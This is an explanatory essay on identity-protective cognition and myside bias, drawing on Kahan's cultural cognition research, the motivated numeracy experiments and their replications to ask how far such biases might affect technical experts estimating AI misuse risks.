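# Identity-Protective Cognition and Myside Bias Among Technical Experts

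## What are identity-protective cognition and myside bias?

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to how well it fits the beliefs of a group that matters to one's identity. Myside bias is the tendency to favour one's own existing opinions when judging evidence, producing arguments or testing hypotheses. Psychologists have studied both mostly in students and members of the public, and less is settled about technical experts. Experts matter because regulators and companies ask them for probabilities when a risk is too new to have a history. Many risks from artificial intelligence are this new, and the people who estimate them often disagree.

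In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a small group of cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group is to succeed in creating malware with the help of a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The specialists all started from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without the model. They then read the same description of a security puzzle that had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, and assumed that this was the hardest puzzle the model could solve. One specialist's final answer was 75%, while another's was 38%.

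Both had sensible reasons. The puzzle was to get past a filter that protects a web application. The first specialist had seen fairly good attackers work hard to avoid such filters, so a model that could beat them looked like a serious asset. After talking with colleagues, the second had come to think that the puzzle's difficulty mattered less than whether it resembled a real network. They disagreed about what a puzzle can reveal about an actual attack. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's estimate of a larger risk.

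Nothing in the workshop points to a hidden motive. The organisers split the specialists into two groups, separating people from the same organisation and mixing public and private employers in each group. The groups still diverged (on this puzzle one finished at 70%, 70% and 75%, the other at 38% and 38%), apparently because their discussions led them to different views of what puzzles prove. So a wide gap between competent people, even one that runs along group lines, is not in itself a sign of bias. Calling it bias requires showing something about how the people on either side weighed the evidence.

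### Motivated reasoning and its relatives

Motivated reasoning is the broadest of the terms. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but most researchers now use the term only when a directional goal overrides accuracy and shapes how a person weighs evidence, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Even a minor preference can have this effect. For example, a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy may look for flaws in the study simply because they enjoy coffee.

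Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a valued group. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) used the idea in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* to explain why Americans with different cultural values fear different hazards. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor most closely associated with the concept, expects it only on factual questions where taking a position has come to signal group membership. In the United States, this is true of the causes of global warming but not of the benefits of medical X-rays, which people of very different outlooks agree about.

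The definition of myside bias doesn't include a goal. People may favour their own opinion because they are attached to it, because the arguments for it come to mind first, or because they are protecting their place in a group. Myside bias is therefore a pattern, and identity protection is one possible cause of it. Identity-protective cognition can also occur without myside bias. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology has no opinion to defend, but may still react to news of its risks the way their group tends to react to new technology.

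Both biases differ from ignorance. Ignorant people lack evidence, and their estimates should improve once they have it, whereas a biased reader has the evidence but misjudges its weight. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that on issues of this kind the members of the public who are best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most divided, so correct information alone will not bring them together. That claim is in dispute. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which better scientific reasoning went with less motivated reasoning, and others in which people used that ability to defend what they already thought.

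Motivated reasoning also differs from lying, because a liar knows that the stated belief differs from the real one. Kunda describes motivated reasoners as people who try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and who draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters earlier, when they search for evidence. Students who want to believe they will do well may recall their past successes more readily than their failures, and then reason quite carefully from those memories. They do not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. The need for a convincing case also limits the bias, since people often accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong enough.

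### Three ways to weigh the same evidence

The difference from confirmation bias is harder to see, and a little arithmetic helps. Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then:

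posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

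Suppose a researcher assigns a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, to the claim that a certain AI model would substantially help criminals. The researcher then reads about a trial whose result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 0.75, a probability of 43%. A second researcher also starts at 20% but finds the result unwelcome, looks for flaws in the trial, and halves the multiplier to 1.5. This gives odds of 0.375, a probability of 27%. The researchers' estimates now differ by 16 percentage points, although they started with the same estimate and read about the same trial.

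The error grows if a researcher discounts only unwelcome results. Suppose both researchers read a second, independent trial that is equally strong but points the other way, with a ratio of one third. For the first researcher, the two trials cancel and the probability returns to 20%. The second takes this welcome result at full value and multiplies 0.375 by one third, which gives odds of 0.125, or a probability of 11%. The evidence was evenly balanced, but it made the second researcher more doubtful of the claim.

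Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio but does not specify where that ratio comes from. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, distinguishes three kinds of reader by the source of their likelihood ratio.

One kind of reader judges the ratio on the evidence alone, looking at the trial's size, controls and measurements, and would judge those methods the same way if the result were reversed. Kahan calls this approach "truth convergent" because a person who starts out wrong can still be corrected by following it.

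Another kind lets the ratio depend on the prior belief. The reader doubts the claim, sees a trial that supports it, and infers that the trial must be flawed. Kahan calls this confirmation bias. Psychologists often use the term more widely, to include people who test a hypothesis they have no stake in by looking only for cases that fit it. In that usage, myside bias is the part of confirmation bias that concerns a person's own opinions. In Kahan's example, someone who is sure that humans are not warming the climate concludes from a contrary report by the US National Academy of Sciences that its members lack expertise on the subject. Bayes' rule allows this inference. It can even be sensible if the effort of checking the evidence would outweigh the harm of being wrong. Researchers still dispute when apparent bias of this sort is ordinary updating, but a reader who always set the ratio this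 way would never discover a mistake.

In identity-protective cognition, the ratio depends on what the conclusion would mean for the reader's group. The reader gives the trial little weight because accepting its result would put them at odds with people whose good opinion they value.

Someone who sees only the answer of 27% cannot tell whether it came from doubt or from loyalty to the group. A loyal member usually holds the group's view already, so the weight they give new evidence will match their prior belief even if that belief has no effect on the weighting. Kahan calls the match spurious, because identity has produced both the belief and the weighting. To separate doubt from loyalty, an experimenter has to change what the evidence means for the group without changing people's prior beliefs about the fact.

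Kahan and several colleagues did roughly this in 2015. They gave some people information about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming, which might make limits on industry unnecessary. People with pro-market sympathies then rated evidence of global warming as much stronger. People with anti-market sympathies found such evidence less convincing than did similar people who had read instead about the need for tighter emission limits. If only prior beliefs about the climate had mattered, reading about a remedy should have made no difference. Many studies of politically motivated reasoning vary the stakes in this or an equivalent way, but many others do not. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that belief and desire are hard to separate, because what people want to be true tends to be what they already think is true.

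### Why protecting a group's belief can pay

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that identity-protective cognition is often rational for the individual. An ordinary person, as one consumer and one voter among millions, cannot alter the risk from climate change or the policy on it, so a mistaken belief about it does them no harm in that respect. But friends and neighbours treat the belief as a sign of whose side the person is on, and the wrong one could lose them emotional and material support on which they depend. It then makes sense to attend to evidence in whatever way produces the belief that fits their group. A person who is good at careful reasoning has even more to gain by using it for that purpose. Society suffers, since groups in which everyone reasons like this will be slow to agree on what the evidence shows, a result Kahan calls the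 "tragedy of the science communication commons".

The argument shows that identity protection would benefit people, but not that this is why they do it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains social behaviour without any weighing of rewards. In this theory, people act by working out, mostly automatically, what a person like them does in a situation like this one. The theory also treats standards for a good justification as norms that vary between communities, including academic disciplines. A scientist with no stake in the outcome could then discount a rival school's evidence simply because people in the field treat such evidence that way.

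Kahan's first premise fails for an expert whose estimate someone will use, because the number may go into a risk model or a safety decision, where an error has consequences. Kahan allows that people acting as professionals may reason differently, because being wrong would defeat their own purposes. Some laboratory evidence suggests that expecting scrutiny helps. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and arbitrary starting numbers. Where experimenters varied the timing of the warning, it worked only if it came before people saw the information. But the participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so the results do not show what happens when wanting to be accurate conflicts with wanting to agree with colleagues.

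An expert's incentives to be accurate may also be weaker than they look. Forecasters suffer for an error only if somebody notices it, and a probability for an event decades away will go unchecked for most of a career, while colleagues can react to it the same week. Kahan raises the possibility that some positions become so central to a field's identity that specialists judge each other's basic competence by whether they accept them. Forecasters whose estimates influence policy also have a reason to skew them deliberately, although that would be dishonesty, not motivated reasoning.

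### What "expert" can mean

"Expertise" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The first is general reasoning ability, which psychologists measure with tests of numeracy (the ability and disposition to use quantitative information) and cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a tempting first answer). The second is knowledge of a domain, such as virology or computer security. This knowledge comes with what Kahan calls professional judgment, the habits of perception and reasoning that people acquire through training and practice in one field. The third is a record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists selected for accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and they may know little about a given subject beforehand. An AI researcher can understand in detail how engineers build a model but never have had a probability forecast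 checked against what happened.

Kahan is cautious about applying this to scientists because the studies that link strong reasoning to greater polarization sampled the general public, and none would have included enough scientists to show whether being one makes a difference. The pattern found in numerate laypeople may also hold for specialists, or specialists' training may protect them from it.

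Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from such people, often for parts of a risk model that nobody has measured. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for power plants. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a Delphi study as one in which experts read briefing materials and independently write down estimates with their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Murray and colleagues used a variant in which the experts discuss their first estimates to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the final numbers mathematically. Their specialists had fifteen minutes per puzzle. The baseline of 25% had come from professional forecasters, so the exercise drew on more than one kind of expertise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to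 AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 estimates from each expert for a single ransomware scenario, each with a best guess, a range and a rationale. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the protocol helps to reduce overconfidence, which is a different problem from wanting to agree with one's group.

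## Do group values shape which risks people see?

The idea that people's fears follow their social loyalties comes from anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people tend to notice dangers when doing so supports their preferred way of life. Calling an activity dangerous gives people a reason to restrict it and to blame those who take part. A group can therefore defend its norms by believing that breaking them endangers everyone and doubting that its own typical activities do harm. On this view, known as the cultural theory of risk, an argument about pollution is partly an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

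Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how much sex, descent, rank or office determines what a person may do. The theory predicts that people who prize self-reliance and free markets will doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce. People who respect hierarchy should doubt them too, because the claim that industry is poisoning the country is also a charge against those who run it. Egalitarians who value solidarity should readily believe the same claim, because they already see industry as a source of inequality and selfishness.

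In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan presents his research programme, cultural cognition, as one of several ways to test Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk. Cultural cognition adds psychological mechanisms to explain how people form such convenient beliefs. Kahan admits that this addition conflicts with how Douglas and Wildavsky understood their theory. His programme also measures values differently from earlier work.

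### Turning ways of life into scores

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first survey tests around 1990, using answers from residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Kahan criticizes this approach because people's answers to items on the same scale were often inconsistent, and because the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no clear prediction about what such a person will fear.

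Kahan's group uses two scales instead, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. People rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements. "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts towards hierarchy, and "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" counts towards egalitarianism. An individualist would agree that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and a communitarian that "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met". The researchers reverse the scores for the egalitarian and communitarian statements, then combine the answers on each scale.

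This gives each person a position on a map with two axes. The researchers often divide the map into four quadrants. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 1* lists these as hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists and egalitarian communitarians. In the survey behind the 2007 study of identity-protective cognition, the dividing lines were the sample's medians, so a "hierarchist" is anyone more hierarchical than the middle respondent and may not be very hierarchical. The same answers might get a different label in a sample of engineers.

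The two scales also hide mixed feelings. Suppose answers run from 1 to 6, and someone strongly agrees both that the government interferes too much and that society must meet everyone's basic needs. The first answer scores 6 and the second, once reversed, scores 1, for an average of 3.5. Someone who agrees only slightly with both scores 4 and 3, which also average 3.5, so the average doesn't distinguish strong, conflicting convictions from weak ones.

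The scales are reliable in the United States by the usual test, Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the items on a scale consistently. In the survey behind the 2007 study, which used 16 items per scale, alpha was 0.81 for hierarchy and 0.77 for individualism. Kahan reports 0.84 and 0.76 for six-item versions. But alpha also tends to rise with the number of items, and a high value doesn't show that a scale measures what its name suggests. Several hierarchy items concern feminism, race and welfare, so a high score might reflect social conservatism more than a preference for hierarchy. When researchers gave an American panel both Kahan's scales and measures in Dake's tradition, the answers fitted the intended structure better for the Dake measures.

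### Which white men are unafraid?

American surveys had found for years that white men worry less than women and minorities about hazards as different as pollution and handguns. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000) describes earlier research which found that most of this "white male effect" came from about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. Kahan and colleagues proposed in 2007 that these men were protecting an identity.

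Their evidence was a telephone survey of 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2005), an earlier draft of the 2007 article, describes the questions and results in detail. Respondents said whether they thought nuclear power, global warming and pollution were serious risks. They answered eight questions about guns, which set the danger of shootings and accidents against the danger of being unable to defend oneself. On abortion, they were asked only whether they agreed that "Women who get abortions are putting their health in danger."

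The draft's average scores for white respondents in two opposite quadrants show the main pattern. Higher scores mean people saw more danger in pollution and similar hazards, in guns, or in abortion.

| White respondents | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| Women, hierarchical individualist | 2.90 | 2.42 | 2.88 |
| Men, egalitarian communitarian | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.32 |
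| Women, egalitarian communitarian | 3.35 | 3.06 | 2.23 |

On gun risks, white men and women differed by 0.37 points if they were hierarchical individualists and by 0.01 if they were egalitarian communitarians. White men in the first group differed from white men in the second by a full point. Environmental risks showed a similar pattern. Once the researchers accounted separately for white male hierarchists, neither sex nor race predicted environmental concern among everyone else. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, later called the phenomenon a "white male hierarch individualist effect", produced by less than a sixth of the population.

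The survey found little evidence for a simpler explanation, that some men just enjoy risk. Answers to its two questions about thrill-seeking had no detectable relation to environmental concern and only a weak one to views on guns. The abortion results are even harder to reconcile with a general taste for risk, because hierarchical white men saw less danger than egalitarian white men in pollution and guns but more in abortion. Among white respondents, hierarchical women saw the most danger in abortion.

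Braman and colleagues had predicted this reversal, which makes it better evidence for their theory than if they had fitted an explanation to the data afterwards. They based the prediction on what each activity means for a person's standing. In a traditional hierarchy, men gain respect through industry, authority and the role of armed protector, so attacks on commerce or guns threaten them most. Women gain respect as mothers, and abortion rights can look like a judgment that motherhood matters less.

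The explanation of racial differences is weaker. Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than white respondents did, even after the researchers adjusted for worldview. The researchers then searched the data for a reason and suggested that some Black Americans endorse traditional family norms to counter racist stereotypes, though they call this conjectural. Some groups were also very small, with only about a dozen hierarchical individualists (8%) among the 153 Black men in the sample.

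The survey also can't show which mental process produced the pattern. The 2005 draft attributed it to "status anxiety", and the 2007 article to identity-protective cognition. The draft lists several other ways values could shape beliefs about risk, including gut feelings, selective memory and greater trust in people who share one's values. Each could produce the averages in the table. Identity-protective cognition is a claim about how people handle evidence, but the survey recorded only what they believed at one moment.

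### What happens when people receive evidence

Two experiments came closer to testing that claim. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Braman and three colleagues studied more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Earlier polls had found that people familiar with the technology tended to like it, which suggested that support would grow as the public learned more. The researchers gave some participants almost no information and others a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits.

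Among people who had read almost nothing, worldview made no clear difference to whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Reading the balanced account divided people by worldview, with most hierarchical individualists concluding that the benefits were greater and most egalitarian communitarians concluding that they were not. Few of these readers had an existing opinion to defend, but they may still have brought general expectations. Someone who thinks that companies usually hide the dangers of their products has a reason to take the paragraph about risks more seriously, whether or not they feel any pressure from a group.

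The second experiment concerned trust in experts. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The fictional author had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers kept these credentials the same, but in some versions he presented the risk as high and well established, and in others as low or uncertain.

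When the author wrote that climate change was a serious risk caused by humans, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. The researchers found a similar reversal for nuclear waste disposal and for laws that let people carry concealed handguns, though it was smaller for nuclear waste. People who judge experts this way will come to believe that most real experts agree with them, because they don't count those who disagree as experts.

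The gap is strikingly large, but its cause is less certain than in the nanotechnology experiment. Most of these people already had views on climate change and guns, so confirmation bias in Kahan's sense could also explain how they judged the author. When the experimenters varied the author's position, they changed both how well it fitted people's prior beliefs and how well it suited their group.

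The experiment also doesn't show how people respond when they learn that nearly all scientists agree. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach argue that if Kahan were right, such messages should drive the public further apart, but that studies have mostly not found this. They say the evidence on climate change points the other way. Kahan had objected that the message in their 2015 experiment did not significantly change the beliefs that mattered most, and they reply that it did. People may well give some weight to the agreement of thousands of scientists even if they dismiss a single author whose view is unwelcome.

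### How much do worldviews explain?

Researchers often summarise the strength of a set of predictors by the share of variance they explain, meaning how much of the difference between people's answers they account for. The 2004 survey allows a demanding test of the two worldview scales because the researchers added them only after entering sex, race, age, income, education, thrill-seeking, party and political ideology.

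| Risk | Variance explained without worldviews | With worldviews |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 21% | 27% |
| Guns | 27% | 40% |
| Abortion | 18% | 21% |

Braman and colleagues describe the environmental result as an increase in explanatory power of nearly 30%. That is correct relative to the original 21%, but the gain is six percentage points, and almost three quarters of the differences between people remained unexplained. The test probably understates the full influence of worldviews, because they overlap with party and ideology and the shared part was credited to those. Even so, nobody could reliably predict a person's view of global warming from these scales.

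The largest gain, for guns, may also come partly from measuring one attitude twice. Two of the eight questions on the gun scale asked about gun control in general, which is a matter of policy, and the individualism scale includes statements that governments regulate and interfere too much. People who dislike regulation will tend to agree with those statements and oppose gun control. The abortion result raises a similar doubt because the link with hierarchy came largely from a few items about traditional gender roles, which are closely related to the abortion debate.

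Critics, including the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, have called cultural cognition circular. If a worldview is little more than a bundle of political attitudes, saying it causes other political attitudes explains very little. Kahan defends the scales as measuring instruments. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he says that people of "different sorts" plainly disagree about climate change, and that the task is to measure those sorts as precisely as possible. He prefers his scales to party and ideology because, he reports, they explain more of the variance.

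That defence works if the aim is to predict who will disagree with whom. It doesn't establish that worldviews cause the disagreement, because a precise measure of a political attitude would also predict well. Kahan has a better answer in the nanotechnology experiment, whose result is hard to explain by circular measurement. No item on either scale mentions nanotechnology, yet people's scores predicted how they would react to information about it, and few had settled views on the subject.

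### Do the findings travel?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and some of the questionnaire items, such as those about "welfare cheats" or special rights for minorities, refer to debates that take a different form or hardly occur in other countries. A weak result abroad could therefore mean that values affect risk perception less there, or only that the questionnaire doesn't measure the relevant values.

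There are signs that the American scales for measuring cultural worldviews are less consistent, and predict risk perceptions less well, in other countries, so researchers in the United Kingdom wrote new ones. *Development and Validation of Novel Scales to Measure Cultural Worldviews* describes how they began with 55 items on hierarchy and 21 on individualism, drawing on existing scales and surveys of British attitudes, and then interviewed 24 people about how they understood the items. After a pilot and a national survey of 1,533 people, they kept nine hierarchy items and six individualism items.

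Some of Kahan's own work extends beyond the United States. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England for the experiment on geoengineering and evidence of warming in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. The Cultural Cognition Project has also described Australia as culturally polarized. These are all wealthy, English-speaking democracies with similar arguments about climate policy, so findings from them provide little evidence about whether the same two scales would predict what people fear in, for example, China or Brazil.

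### From group averages to a single expert

Even a large difference between groups can reveal little about an individual member. In the 2004 survey, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.80 on environmental concern and egalitarian communitarians averaged 3.35, but scores varied widely within each group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen egalitarian communitarian would be more concerned than a randomly chosen hierarchical individualist about 74% of the time.

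Findings about the public are harder to extend to experts. Technical training may not remove every social difference in how people see risk. Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which men and women differed even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment, and Braman and colleagues cite research linking worldviews to the risk perceptions of experts as well as laypeople. But these are differences in opinion, not in how scientists weighed the same evidence. In an interview with InformalScience, Kahan said that researchers need to study how different styles of reasoning interact, including whether people with a given worldview take a different attitude to science when they are using it.

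The scales may also cover the wrong groups. Two specialists could give identical answers about equality and government but belong to rival schools of thought, with different teachers, employers and journals. If loyalty to a school affected how they judged a new result, a questionnaire about welfare and women's rights would not detect it. Researchers would need to run an experiment on the specialists themselves, using evidence from their own field, and measure which groups' respect they want to keep.

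## Does skill with numbers make polarization worse?

Technical experts are usually better with numbers than other people, so it matters whether that skill weakens the influence of group loyalty. Researchers have tested this mainly on the general public. Their experiments compare two competing theories of public disagreement, which Kahan, Dawson and colleagues set out in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017.

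One theory, the science comprehension thesis, holds that people disagree about risks because scientific evidence is hard to follow and most of them judge it by quick impressions. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree least, because they can see what the data show whichever side they are on.

The rival theory, the identity-protective cognition thesis, predicts that on questions that divide groups, people who are good with numbers will disagree most. According to the thesis, they want to agree with their own side as much as anyone does, and they are better able to find support for its view.

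Many researchers favoured the comprehension thesis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2006 that cultural cognition was largely a product of "bounded rationality", the mental shortcuts people take because careful thought is slow and tiring. The Cultural Cognition Project describes this as the orthodox view in decision science. This view implies that people who think more carefully should show less bias.

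The two theories also imply different remedies. People who accept the comprehension thesis tend to recommend either better science education or handing decisions about risk to expert regulators insulated from politics. Both proposals assume that skill protects against bias. If it doesn't, the regulators might be divided along the same lines as the public.

Surveys seemed to favour the identity-protective thesis. Kahan and six colleagues reported in 2012 that the Americans who understood science best were the most divided on issues such as climate change and nuclear power. This counts against the comprehension thesis, but it doesn't show that anyone misjudged evidence. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and be surer which position their side takes, or they may have read more of what their own side writes. Either could divide them further even if they judged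 everything they read by the same standard.

### Reflective people judge a test

Kahan next ran an experiment on the tendency to think twice, described in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013). In it, 1,750 American adults took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which 13% of participants worked out. The average score on the test was 0.65 out of 3.

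Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Before answering, one group read only that psychologists believe it is. The other two groups also read about the result of a recent study. One was told that people who accept the evidence of climate change had scored higher, and the other that people who reject it had scored higher. This is a switched-result experiment, in which everyone judges the same study, but the result makes one side look better for some participants and the other side look better for the rest.

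| Who was reported to score higher | Left-leaning participants' rating | Right-leaning participants' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Liberals and conservatives both had a higher opinion of the test when it made their own side look open-minded, and the effect was about equally strong in each group. Kahan also found no sign that conservatives were less reflective than liberals, which some psychologists had expected them to be.

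The evidence that reflection made this bias worse is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Among people who had read that climate sceptics score higher, the political gap in ratings grew with a person's own test score, and this trend was statistically significant. Among people who had read the opposite, the trend was close to zero. Under Kahan's theory, the gap should grow in both groups.

There is also a fairly innocent explanation for why the gap grew in one group. Participants had to notice that a report about test scores reflected on people like themselves, and careful readers are more likely to notice. Kahan includes this in his own account, arguing that reflective people feel more pressure to protect their group because they see more clearly what is at stake for it. But in that case, the extra bias comes at least partly from reading more attentively, and it might disappear if the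 experimenter spelled out the implication for everyone.

Another limitation is that the question had no right answer, so when the left and the right disagreed about the test, nobody could say which side had misjudged it.

### A table that misleads at first glance

The experiment in *Motivated Numeracy* used a problem with a right answer. In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. Participants then read about an invented study. In the version some of them read, researchers tried a new skin cream on patients with a rash and, two weeks later, counted how many had got better or worse.

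| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

The number 223 stands out, and most people compare it with one of its neighbours. Comparing along the row shows that far more users got better than got worse, but ignores what happens to people without the cream. Comparing down the column shows that more users than non-users got better, but ignores that there were more users to begin with. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works.

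Solving the problem requires comparing rates. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who didn't use it. The correct answer is therefore that users were more likely to get worse.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. For half the people who read about the cream, they swapped the column headings but not the numbers. The shortcuts then suggested that the cream was harmful, while the rates showed that it helped. A person who answered by instinct would be wrong in either version.

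Across the whole experiment, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream problem, although even in the top half of numeracy scorers, only 48% got it right. Among roughly the top tenth, who answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75% did. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well.

### The same numbers, relabelled as gun control

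The remaining participants saw the same four numbers, this time as counts of cities. One row was for cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the other was for cities that had not. The columns showed in how many cities crime fell or rose over the following year. The researchers again swapped the headings for half of these participants, so the data supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

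Politics now made a large difference. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare fairly typical liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans at two levels of numeracy. Among people who answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

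The next table shows where the extra 20 points came from. For each political group, it gives the model's estimate of how much more often people with high numeracy chose the right answer than people with low numeracy, with 95% margins of error.

| What the data showed | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Their own side was right | 21 points (±16) | 32 points (±20) |
| The other side was right | 3 points (±16) | 11 points (±20) |

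In this experiment, highly numerate people read welcome data much more accurately than less numerate people did, and unwelcome data only slightly more accurately, if at all. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome data therefore grew with numeracy, but the more numerate were still more accurate on average. Writers who cite the experiment to show that skill makes people more biased often miss that the more numerate were no worse at reading unwelcome data.

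Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by selective effort. People begin with a shortcut and look harder only if they dislike the answer it gives. Highly numerate people who like that answer therefore make the same mistake as everyone else. Among people who dislike it, only those with enough skill find the rates that support their side. On this account, less numerate people want the welcome answer just as much but can't always reach it.

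*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy? (2024)*, a philosophical critique, argues that this mechanism involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning in Kahan's own sense. The objection has some force, because a person who checks an unwelcome shortcut and finds the true rates has read the data correctly, and politics has influenced only how long they looked. But someone who checks only unwelcome findings will still accumulate beliefs that favour their side, because errors that please them go uncorrected. The distinction matters more for remedies. If the problem is selective effort, making people check every result may be enough, but people who distort what they find will need something else.

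The experiment is strong evidence that politics affected how people read the table, but fairly weak evidence that numeracy made this worse. The 20-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the data are compatible with a difference as small as 4 points. In the regression model, the term that tests whether numeracy widens the gap has a z-score of 2.17 (p ≈ 0.03), while the term for the political gap at average numeracy has a z-score of 6.02.

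Few participants were highly numerate, which helps to explain the uncertainty. If the top tenth was spread evenly across the four versions and both political sides, each combination had only about 14 of these people. The model uses everyone's answers, but its estimates at the top of the numeracy scale still depend heavily on few people.

People often cite this one experiment for three claims that should be kept separate. The weakest is that partisans misread unwelcome data. A somewhat stronger claim is that skill with numbers does not remove the gap between how well people read welcome and unwelcome data. The strongest, which made the paper famous, is that skill widens this gap. This third claim, the motivated numeracy hypothesis, could be false even if the other two are true.

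### Do partisans misread unwelcome data?

Usually they do, though the effect may be much smaller than the original experiment suggested. The best evidence comes from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. They tested 2,355 Americans from a panel recruited at random to represent the whole country. Each participant was given one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Participants stated their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table containing the same numbers as Kahan's.

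People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval about 5 to 13.5 points). Kahan's gaps of 25 and 45 points are much larger, though not directly comparable, because they describe people some distance from the political centre.

Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether prior beliefs could explain the result, since people may doubt a surprising finding whether or not it embarrasses their side. Adjusting for how well the answer fit a person's existing factual beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, to about 8 points. A good fit with those beliefs added another 6 points. Prior beliefs as measured here therefore don't explain the whole political gap, though it's unclear how well such an adjustment can separate loyalty from reasonable doubt.

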